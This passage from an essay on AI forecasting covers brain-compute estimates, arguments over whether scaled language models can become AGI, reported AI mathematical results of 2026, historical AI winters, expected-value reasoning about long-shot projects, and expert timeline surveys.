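People still had to label the photographs, but text doesn't need labels because a program can hide the next word and use it as the right answer. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a type of network that can relate each word in a passage directly to every other word and process all the words of a training passage at once. OpenAI trained increasingly large transformers to predict text, going from 117 million adjustable connections in 2018 to 1.5 billion in 2019 and 175 billion in 2020. The 2020 model, GPT-3, could often do a task it had no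 special training for, such as correcting grammar, when its instructions included a few examples.

McCarthy had said that fundamental new ideas would most likely be needed. Whether the transformer counts as one is a matter of judgment. Its architecture was new and clever, but it was trained with essentially the same backpropagation method described in 1986.

### How much computing power a mind might need

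Two estimates from 1998 had already suggested that the computers of the time were too slow. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose work engineers understood well enough to imitate. By his reckoning it detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program would need at least 100 instructions for each detection:

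$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain weighs roughly 100,000 times as much as the retina, so Moravec put its capacity at about $10^{14}$ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

In the same year Bostrom counted connections. He took 100 billion neurons with 5,000 connections each, and supposed that each connection carries about 100 signals a second and that a signal contains 5 bits:

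$$10^{11} \times 5{,}000 \times 100 \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17}$$

He rounded this to $10^{17}$ operations per second and used it as his upper figure, with Moravec's as the lower one. The comparison below is rough, particularly because AI chips use less precise arithmetic than the supercomputers of 2002 did.

| Estimate or machine | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| A good desktop computer, 2002 | about $10^{10}$ |
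| Earth Simulator in Japan, the fastest computer of 2002 | $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Moravec's estimate for the brain | $10^{14}$ |
| One leading AI chip, 2025 | about $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain | $10^{17}$ |
| One of the largest AI data centres, 2026 | more than $10^{20}$ |

A small team like Goertzel's or Voss's was therefore working with machines thousands of times too slow by the lower estimate and millions of times too slow by the higher one. Moravec's forecast about cheap machines was very good. By the end of 2022, a gaming graphics card that cost about $1,600 came close to his figure.

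Even a rich project would have lacked the computing power to train a model like GPT-3 in 2002. The Earth Simulator had over a third of the power that Moravec thought a brain needed, but his figure was for running a finished mind, and a neural network needs far more computation to learn than to give one answer. Training GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The Earth Simulator would have needed more than 250 years to do them at full speed, and a desktop computer about a million.

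If somebody on the SL4 list had designed a transformer in 2002, they could have trained only a toy version on the hardware of the time, and critics would have counted it as another failure. The failure of small networks before about 2010 was therefore very weak evidence about large ones. Slow hardware doesn't excuse every failure, however. Cyc's main problem was missing knowledge, and Voss had said that existing hardware was good enough for his design. The excuse is also easy to abuse, because anybody can blame a failure on slow computers afterwards, though Moravec had committed himself to a number in advance.

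### The same claim about language models

The most debated claim about approaches to AI is now that large language models will never become AGI. Most people who make this claim don't object to neural networks in general. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may well use another kind of deep network. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep networks with something else.

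In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main academic society in America, published a survey with 475 respondents. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The *New York Times*, in an article quoted at length in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, described this as a judgement on the methods behind today's technology. The survey question was slightly different, because it was about scaling, and engineers can also change the methods they scale. They have already done so by training models to reason before answering, which was neither a wholly new approach nor just a bigger version of the old one. The result is also not a forecast of when AGI will come. The newspaper noted that the missing idea might arrive tomorrow, although it thought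 the industry would then need years to develop it.

The same article quoted Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, who said that programs which predict the next word or pixel do something very different from what people do. This is true of the training task, but it doesn't show how much a network can learn from it. For example, a network needs some grasp of a proof to predict the next line well.

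*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, is far more definite. Its writer put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at much less than 1 in 1,000, and later that month put the chance by the end of 2034 at much less than 1 in 5,000. The main argument is that general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience, and that AI learns extremely slowly.

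The writer's example is AlphaStar, a program from Google DeepMind that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated a large collection of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The writer generously supposed that a human professional plays for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which is about 23 years of practice:

$$\frac{60{,}000}{23} \approx 2{,}600$$

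People therefore learn the game at least 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar. Some top players also thought AlphaStar stopped rising in the rankings because it kept facing the same few opponents, who learned its habits while it did not learn theirs.

The writer then gave five reasons why more data and computing power won't make up for this:

- Repeating the growth so far in *reinforcement learning* (training by trial, error and reward) would take five times the world's annual electricity output, by a calculation of the philosopher Toby Ord.
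- Nobody has found a way for AI to learn from video as well as it learns from text.
- For many skills there is hardly any data. Psychotherapists, for instance, rarely record their sessions.
- Most jobs keep changing, and a program that needs thousands of times as many examples as a person will always be behind.
- Even where data is plentiful, language models don't generalise. Among the trillions of words they had produced, the writer knew of no correct and new idea in any academic field.

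The AlphaStar comparison measures experience, which a program can accumulate quickly. DeepMind ran so many games in parallel that the final training took 44 days, far less than 23 years. The inefficiency is therefore a serious obstacle only where a program can't practise by itself. It can practise StarCraft, mathematics and much of programming, because software can check the result. It can't practise therapy this way, because simulated sessions wouldn't show which treatments help real patients. The shortage of data is therefore a much stronger argument against AI matching therapists than against it matching mathematicians.

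Ord's calculation gives a limit for one way of improving models, assuming the efficiency of one method. It doesn't rule out a more efficient method, and engineers have often got past such limits by finding one.

The last reason was already doubtful when the essay appeared. In May 2025 Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and an automatic test selects the best. Among other things, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known until then. One Slashdot commenter mentioned AlphaEvolve, and another replied that a single invention was a poor return on so much investment. The automatic test arguably deserves part of the credit too, but "not one example" was still too strong.

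Even a reader who found all five reasons convincing should hesitate over the number. Suppose somebody is 95% sure that they rule out AGI by 2032, and would otherwise give it a 10% chance. That leaves

$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

or 0.5%, five times the writer's upper limit. To get below 0.1% they would have to be more than 99% sure of the argument. The writer noticed a temptation to choose a more cautious number and put it down to a wish to follow the herd, but ordinary doubt about one's own reasoning would have been a good enough reason.

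Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, accepted for the sake of argument that language models can never be AGI, and denied that AGI must then be far off. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote in 2026. If all one knows about a period is that it has lasted $s$ years so far, a common rule of thumb gives the chance that it will last at least $t$ more as

$$\frac{s}{s+t}$$

With $s = 9$, there is an even chance of another advance as big as the transformer within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dated to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He added that the big companies could immediately put enormous computing power behind a new idea. The rule is crude, since it uses only one number and ignores everything else known about the subject. But it does show that someone who rules out language models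 still needs a separate argument for a delay of decades.

### Sceptics who changed their minds

One sceptic, a specialist in AIXI (the ideal reasoner that Yudkowsky and Loosemore had argued about), suspected in 2025 that much of the recent progress was an illusion, but conceded early in 2026. The sceptic had thought that models might be doing well on tests because they had seen similar questions in training. If so, the illusion would show up in measurements of how long a task they could handle.

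The research group METR makes such measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the time that skilled people typically take over tasks which the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, it was about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Ten months later, the trend would have given

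$$110 \times 2^{10/7} \approx 296 \text{ minutes}$$

which is just under five hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 at about that time, and METR's range for it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The sceptic had made a bet on these measurements, conceded it, and wrote that very short timelines now seemed more likely than not. The loser added that both sides had hoped for the opposite result.

The range was so wide because few of the test's tasks were still hard. Only 19 would take a person more than eight hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, and four reliably.

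Other researchers have not changed their minds. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* mentioned a growing number who regarded language models as a dead end.

### Mathematics in late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all from one unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made headway on around one in eleven. Almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. They very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The program Lean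 has checked the proofs of 42% of the results step by step.

Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a fast computer might be expected to be good at finding.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described his astonishment that the model had used his favourite trick in solutions to two unrelated problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a distant part of mathematics, and he had used it a few times himself with surprising success. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Seeing that a known trick will work in an unexpected place counts as having an idea, even though the trick was Sauer's. Mathematicians publish papers about such insights, and Sauer himself said that they tend to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

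In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but had no doubt that practical uses would follow once people understood the new ideas in them.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal models. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, then ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. djbinder recalled that people had made fun of these models a few years earlier because they couldn't reliably multiply.

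These results refute the claim that language models can't produce an idea that is both correct and new, at least in mathematics. The essay expressed doubt that a model would do so even with a million times more data and computing power, but one did less than a year later. The results also refute Minsky's remark about high intellectual levels, as applied to neural networks.

### Research tasks and learning on the job

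Mathematics suits these programs unusually well because a problem is stated exactly and stays the same while the program works on it, and a proof can be checked. Ordinary research is messier. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without any help, 46% of the tasks in its own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied a great deal with the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

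eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that in an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had required at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they had also received much more computing power, so nobody could say how much of the increase was due to the agents.

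Judgement was another weak point. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes case studies in which agents rewrote scientific programs to run far faster. One rewritten program completed a genetic analysis in 27 seconds instead of 1,610. But the agents couldn't reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty code with complete confidence.

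These systems were therefore not yet human-level AI in late 2026, and it was unclear whether they would stay limited. Their success rate had doubled in seven months, so their remaining failures were poor evidence of a permanent limit, but the unsolved tasks may be hard for a different reason than those already solved.

The best candidate for such a reason is *continual learning*, which means learning from experience after training has finished. A company normally stops changing the connections in a language model before releasing it. The model can still learn a good deal within one task. It can read instructions, try something, see it fail and do better. Agents given at least 12 hours on a task, with feedback along the way, keep improving. They can also keep notes and read them later. But the network is unchanged when the job is over, whereas a person who has spent six months in an office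 has acquired habits and hunches that nobody could write down.

The mathematical results don't bear on this, because a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis with fixed connections and start on the next problem knowing no more than before. AlphaStar's opponents, who worked out how it played and changed their tactics, are a better test, and so are the therapist and the factory worker with an obscure machine. The essay's arguments about changing conditions and missing data are about cases like these, and the results from late 2026 do little to strengthen or weaken them.

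These limits may also matter less than they seem to. Companies release new models every few months and can train each one on what users taught earlier ones, so the slow learning happens between versions. In the meantime, fixed models might do most intellectual work well enough. If the limits are fundamental, as the sceptics think, someone will have to find a new method.

The theorem of 1969 has a modern counterpart. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no transformer that has to answer immediately can solve certain step-by-step problems at every length, however it is trained. One such problem is tracking five cups through a long series of swaps. A transformer can solve it by writing down the cups' positions after each swap. As with exclusive-or, the limit was real, but it applied to a design that engineers could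 change.

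## The reply that work continues whatever the timeline

The AI builders of the early 2000s replied to their critics that even if their own projects failed, people would keep trying until something worked. Rafal Smigrodzki, a member of the Extropians list, wrote in June 2002 that AI research had not been "what it was cracked up to be, but it will". A few days earlier, Leitl had wished that people would stop experimenting with self-improving programs. Michael Roy Ames (2002) answered that he was "not going to stop trying" and that nobody could make people stop, since millions of computers around the world could run such experiments.

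In 2021, Yudkowsky set out the argument more fully in an imaginary 1988 conversation between himself and Hans Moravec, outlined below.

1. Human brains are intelligent, so the problem of building something intelligent has a solution.
2. People keep working on the problem and make progress, though slowly.
3. If a problem has a solution and people keep working on it, somebody will probably find the solution.
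4. So somebody will probably build AGI eventually.

Yudkowsky thought this was likely, though not logically certain. If he was right, one group's failure settles very little, because other groups will carry on.

### What the argument answers

Brains show that a physical object can be intelligent, but not that a computer program can. In his 2007 talk, Goertzel considered the objection that the brain might rely on strange quantum effects, and answered that engineers would then just have to build a quantum computer. This doesn't answer Penrose, who thinks that the brain does something no computation can do. A quantum computer can do some calculations much faster than an ordinary one, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary one couldn't compute with enough time. If Penrose is right, the existence of brains still suggests that an intelligent machine is possible, but not that a computer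 could be one.

The existence of brains also doesn't show how hard it is to build human-level AI. The fact that evolution, an unguided process, produced intelligence doesn't mean that engineers should manage it fairly easily, because only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to consider the question. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would find that evolution had succeeded on theirs.

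The argument also depends on how much effort people make. Suppose that the world's researchers have a 2% chance of building human-level AI in any year, if nobody has built it before. The chance that they succeed within $n$ years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

which is 64% after 50 years, 87% after 100 and 98% after 200. A smaller yearly chance would take longer to add up, but it would get there too. Now suppose that interest fades and the yearly chance falls by a tenth every year, to 1.8%, then 1.62%, and so on. The chance that anybody *ever* succeeds is then

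$$1 - \prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1 - 0.02 \times 0.9^k\right) \approx 0.18$$

or 18%, even though a few people never give up. The argument is therefore a good answer to "never" if the effort lasts, and a poor one if it dwindles.

This reply does not answer the claim that a particular approach will fail. Loosemore could have been right about every design that anyone on the AGI list was working on, and somebody else could still have succeeded later with a different one. Nor does it answer Finney, who had already granted that AI would presumably come within reach one day. Noziglia was unusual among the critics on the lists in saying that human-level AI was impossible. The others had not disputed the conclusion that the builders were defending.

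The argument doesn't include a date, as Yudkowsky stressed in 2021. Moravec's 1988 book had projected human-level AI for about 2010, because he expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations a second by then and thought the brain did about as much. Ten years later he raised his estimate for the brain tenfold. Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second well before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Moravec had a good graph of the first and almost no information about the other two. Yudkowsky thought people almost never get the timing of a new invention right until it is about two years away, and often not even then. Goertzel had said in 2007 that it was much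 easier to predict what would happen than when, and that even Microsoft couldn't tell how long the next version of Windows would take.

Both men had still given dates. In September 1999 Yudkowsky explained that he expected AI researchers to need until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box" without him in charge. He hoped to achieve AI by 2005. Continued effort gave him a reason to expect AI eventually, but didn't support either date.

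### Whether the effort lasted

Histories of AI usually describe two "winters", when funding and interest fell sharply. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a 2023 forum post, gives the traditional dates as 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. These periods are the obvious tests of whether people keep working on AI after it has disappointed them.

The whole field was vulnerable to a change of policy in a single office. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), one Pentagon agency, DARPA, supplied most of the American money for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. DARPA began by funding open-ended research at a few universities and moved towards work with military uses.

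But historians disagree about how bad the 1970s were. Muehlhauser (2016), who compared several histories for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that some begin a winter in about 1973, with cuts at DARPA and the Lighthill report in Britain, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson described 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the first winter never happened. One of his growth figures rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The British government restored funding in the early 1980s after a report by John Alvey, partly because Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project. Because several countries were competing, the loss of one government's support could not end the work.

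AI did go through a slump in the late 1980s, and some researchers had seen it coming. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which they warned one another about inflated expectations. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that investors stopped backing new companies. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, which hurt students and young researchers most. But Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. Some companies carried on with the same kind of program but called it "business logic".

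Many people kept working on AI, but far fewer kept working on human-level AI, which the argument requires. Muehlhauser's impression was that after about 1973 few experts even discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems".

Neural networks had a harder time than the rest of the field. Funding for them had almost disappeared after 1969, and textbooks of the 1980s left them out. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes an article by a journalist who interviewed Yann LeCun and wrote that neural networks were then "practically a dead field". LeCun had to seek out the few people, such as Hinton, who still took them seriously. The revival came mostly from outside the leading AI laboratories, and some of the researchers were psychologists, engineers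 or physicists. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence. LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs had a practical task, and by 1996 their network was reading cheques in commercial machines.

Another line of work that led to language models didn't count as AI even to the people paying for it. In the 1970s a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek wanted a computer to take dictation. They had a program learn from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which, instead of writing down the rules of English. Much of the text came from IBM's lawyers, who had transcribed 100 million words of documents while defending the company in an antitrust case. Large language models also learn by predicting words, though with a far more powerful kind of program.

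These people persisted, as those who made the argument had predicted somebody would, but few of them needed to believe that human-level AI was possible, because they were working on practical tasks such as reading cheques and transcribing speech. In one way this strengthens the argument, because work that pays for itself can survive a loss of faith in the larger goal. But it offered little comfort to Goertzel or Voss, because most of the progress came from people who were not trying to build human-level AI, as they were.

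It also bears on a 2005 disagreement on SL4. Michael Wilson had suggested that the first AGI might be the work of "one mad genius" with a team to carry out the instructions. Justin Corwin (2005), in *Fwd*, replied that even very able people get stuck, lose interest or run out of ideas, and that AI would need a culture of exploration to keep it going. His example was Google, whose two founders had one simple idea but relied on other people to design much of the machinery behind it. Corwin was closer to the truth. The paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, who built on decades of other people's work.

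Work on AI could still collapse. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* defines a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly world investment in AI, and gives a 5% chance of one by 2030. But the boom that followed deep learning quickly outgrew the 1980s boom, according to *Communications of the ACM*, so even half of today's spending would be far more than the field had in any earlier period.

### When a long shot is worth taking

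The builders also argued, on practical grounds, that they should keep working even if the critics were probably right. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), Yudkowsky complains that the inventor Ray Kurzweil only wanted to predict the Singularity and never thought of influencing it. Somebody who wants to influence the outcome can't wait for the argument to be settled.

Suppose that a project costs \$10 million, that success would be worth \$1 billion, and that the chance of success is 2%. In millions of dollars, the expected gain is

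$$0.02 \times 1{,}000 - 10 = 10$$

A critic who predicts that the project will fail has a 98% chance of being right, but the project is still a good investment because any chance of success above 1% is enough.

But the critic's argument still matters, because if the builder accepts that the chance is really 0.5%, the expected gain becomes an expected loss of \$5 million. A better alternative would also change the answer. Suppose method B costs the same as the original method, A, and has a 5% chance of producing the same result.

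| Choice | Chance of success | Expected gain, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 2% | 10 |
| B only | 5% | 40 |
| Both, if their chances are independent | 6.9% | 49 |
| Both, if A can work only when B does | 5% | 30 |

Someone with \$10 million should choose B, because staying with A gives up \$30 million of expected value. Someone with \$20 million should try both if the methods would fail for unrelated reasons, because A then adds \$9 million. If A can succeed only where B would succeed anyway, the money spent on A is wasted. An approach claim can therefore be a good reason to change methods even for a person who is happy to take long odds, and the reply that the work will continue doesn't help that person decide which work to do.

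The calculation also assumes that whoever pays will wait for the result and cares about all of its benefits, which is often untrue of investors. In January 2002 Yudkowsky said this was one of the largest reasons, perhaps the largest, why his institute was a nonprofit. He expected an investor with voting control to ask for something simpler that could go on sale in six months, and he thought anything made in that time would be a toy program that led nowhere. His concern was reasonable, although the cheque readers at Bell Labs suggest that a product can sometimes sustain a long line of research.

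### Dangerous and incompetent at once

Leitl wanted the builders to stop because success might also do harm. On 13 June 2002 he wrote that he took little notice of AI researchers because of their "abysmal track record", and that their failures were a good thing, since they gave everyone else more time. Smigrodzki asked why, in that case, Leitl was so angry with Yudkowsky. He pointed out that Leitl objected to these projects as a danger to everybody but also dismissed them as too incompetent to get properly started, and asked which it was.

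Leitl replied within two hours that he couldn't think of any current attempt that was a threat, and that if he had thought such efforts had a chance, he would have used explosives instead of words. But he thought the ideas were dangerous because they might motivate people with a better chance of succeeding, so arguing against them was worth the time.

They also disagreed about Goertzel. Smigrodzki had quoted his estimate that an AGI would take a few hundred thousand lines of code, far fewer than Windows, with 10 to 20 learning algorithms and about 100 adjustable settings. Leitl didn't dispute the size, since the human genome isn't very large either, but he objected that the hard part was the information the program would have to contain, which Goertzel's outline left out. He also asked what Goertzel's earlier programs had achieved.

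Leitl's position was consistent. He made an approach claim about the existing projects, and he expected other people to carry on after those projects failed. He accepted the builders' argument that work would continue, and that prospect was what worried him.

A project can even be dangerous and incompetent at the same time. Take the project with a 2% chance of success, and suppose that success has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs \$10 billion. The expected gain, again in millions, is

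$$0.02 \times (0.9 \times 1{,}000 - 0.1 \times 10{,}000) - 10 = -12$$

Although the project will almost certainly fail, it would still be better not to try. The disaster that Leitl feared is so large that this would be true even if the chance of success were far smaller.

He was right about the ideas. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and suggested the name AGI, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The small projects of 2002 mostly failed, but some of the people who talked about them later started or funded much larger ones.

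### Deutsch, Goertzel and the missing money

In October 2012 the physicist David Deutsch published an essay in which he shared the builders' optimism that AGI was possible but had an extremely low opinion of their work towards it. In a passage on the Oxford Martin School's website, he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He was certain that AGI was possible because of a principle he says he proved in the 1980s, which holds that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process as accurately as anyone likes. If the principle is true, a program could do whatever a brain can do, but Landgrebe and Smith call it a conjecture.

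Deutsch thought the field lacked a philosophical account of how people create new explanations, and that without one nobody could program a computer to do it. He held to this in a later talk. According to the summary in Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, he said that AGI was inevitable but very hard, that there was no sign it was imminent, and that progress in AI was not progress in AGI.

A reader quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that Bayesian networks and some kinds of neural network were important advances. Neural networks turned out to be a very good example. Hinton and his students won the ImageNet contest the same autumn Deutsch's essay appeared, and the programs that were proving famous conjectures in 2026 descend from that line of work. If the test is creating new explanations, a new proof of an old conjecture is at least a large step towards passing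 it. Deutsch could answer that these programs are still only AI. But if no advance in AI can count as progress towards AGI, his charge that there has been no progress would have been just as true the day before somebody succeeded, so it can't help anyone forecast when AGI will arrive.

Goertzel replied to the essay the same month. He agreed that AGI was possible but denied that achieving it required a breakthrough in philosophy. He blamed its absence on weak computers, the difficulty of making many different parts work together, and a lack of money.

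The explanation about computers was the best of these because it could be tested. Computers got faster regardless of Goertzel's funding, and neural networks then improved enormously. The explanation about money is harder to judge. In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and The New Atlantis (2009) reported that three years later he told an audience he had seven years left. But he had said it would take ten years "if we really tried", so this forecast, like his forecasts for Novamente, could be proved wrong only if someone funded the work.

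A condition doesn't have to make a forecast untestable. Goertzel could have named a sum and a deadline, and then anyone who paid it would have found out. He could also have said how likely he thought the money was. If he gave AGI by 2016 a 50% chance with full funding and 1% without, and thought there was a 10% chance of getting the funding, his overall forecast would have been

$$0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.01 = 0.059$$

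or about 6%. These numbers are invented, but a forecast of that kind can be right or wrong whatever the funders do, and it sounds very different from "ten years".

Later events only partly support Goertzel's excuse. Progress became much faster once companies spent billions of dollars on AI, so money clearly mattered. But they spent it on neural networks, so the results don't show whether his design would have worked. They also spent it because a network trained on two graphics cards had already done something impressive. In December 2017 Goertzel's company, SingularityNET, raised about \$36 million by selling a digital currency. Much of that was for a marketplace where AI programs could trade services, so it wasn't a fair test of his design. It did show that he could sometimes raise a large sum and that the money alone was not enough.

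## What experts said, and how forecasts scored

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the summer project there that launched the field. All the living members of that project attended, along with other prominent researchers. On the first day the organisers had everyone vote on the earliest that machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". They did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) later obtained and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

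| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Of the 123 voters, 100 did not expect human-level AI before 2056. By that measure, Finney and Leitl had been well within the mainstream, and many voters shared even Noziglia's view that human-level AI was impossible.

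*AI@50 Survey*, by AI Impacts, repeats Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students rather than experts, and that some may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness.

Another vote from the same day supports the second caution. The organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and only 15 of 110 voters said never. If all 110 had also voted on the main question, then at most 15 of the 50 people who answered "never" to that question did so again, and at most 13 skipped the second vote. That leaves at least 22 who thought people would one day know enough to simulate human thought, but that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. They most likely counted something besides thought as an aspect of intelligence. If so, not all of them were denying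 that a machine could do a person's intellectual work.

Pessimists had done well in an earlier poll. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at the level of an adult. A quarter of them said more than 50 years, and they were right. The 17% who said 20 years and the 19% who said 50 were wrong. (Michie's published percentages add up to only 62, so some people presumably gave no answer.)

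### Asking people who were trying to build it

In March 2009 Goertzel, his father Ted and the researcher Seth Baum surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on general AI in Washington. Seventeen were actively doing AI research. Six were doctoral students and one was a patent attorney. The survey asked about four milestones (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). Müller and Bostrom give the median dates by which respondents saw an even chance of reaching three of them: 2030 for doing as well as a nine-year-old at school, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

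One respondent commented that a program might pass a school exam through advances in language processing "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". Others expected AI to produce Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test, because to pass for human, a machine would have to hide its superior abilities and fake a lot of human quirks.

Goertzel blamed his lack of progress partly on a shortage of money, but most respondents doubted that even \$100 billion a year would help much. Several thought it would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to making money and administering grants. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) adds that respondents were especially sceptical about spending it on only a few approaches. Later spending on neural networks suggests that they were wrong.

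Most of the people at AGI-09 expected human-level AI within a few decades, while four fifths of those at AI@50 did not expect it within 50 years. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their AGI-09 results broadly agreed with those of AI@50, which overstates the similarity.

Two obvious reasons for the gap are selection and wording. The people who answer may not be typical of experts in general, since somebody who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to travel to a conference about building it. The wording matters because "every other aspect of human intelligence" is a much higher bar than passing a school exam. It is perhaps also higher than Nobel-quality science, which doesn't require abilities such as a sense of humour.

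### One question for four groups

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that helps to separate these reasons, because they asked four groups the same question. They coined the term *high-level machine intelligence* to avoid association with any particular camp, and defined it as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such a machine existed, assuming no major disruption to science.

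| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

For all groups together, the median years were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The philosophers' conference had attracted many critics of AI, including Hubert Dreyfus, who gave a keynote speech, but its participants' forecasts were only eight years later than those of the AGI enthusiasts. If the choice of people explained most of the difference between AI@50 and AGI-09, these two groups should have been much further apart. The wording at AI@50 therefore probably mattered more.

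That conclusion is uncertain, because most of the people invited from outside the AGI conferences did not reply. The invitation included a note that Bostrom would use the answers in a book on superintelligence, and a researcher who thought the subject silly might well have deleted it. If the 71 leading authors who did not reply all expected human-level AI to take centuries, the group's true median would be far later than 2050.

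Very few respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey said human-level AI was impossible. Asked when there would be a 50% chance of it, only 4% answered "never", and 16.5% did so for a 90% chance. But the answers weren't very consistent. About 30 of the 170 respondents chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked which lines of research might contribute most, yet only two said there would never be even a 10% chance of such a machine. The rest of those 30 or so were guessing, unless they read the statement as being about any single method.

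The survey began within weeks of the ImageNet contest that made neural networks popular again. About 40% of respondents chose neural networks as a likely contributor to human-level AI, slightly fewer than chose cognitive science or designs that integrate many mental abilities. A third chose methods that were still completely unknown.

### Superintelligence, tasks and jobs

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 25% said never, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and none said within ten years, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*.

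Etzioni asked about machines that surpass people, while Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that match them. A fellow who expected human-level AI in 2040 and something much better in 2050 would have answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni. Etzioni's result is therefore compatible with a median of 2040 for human-level AI, but not with the earlier survey's very few "never" answers.

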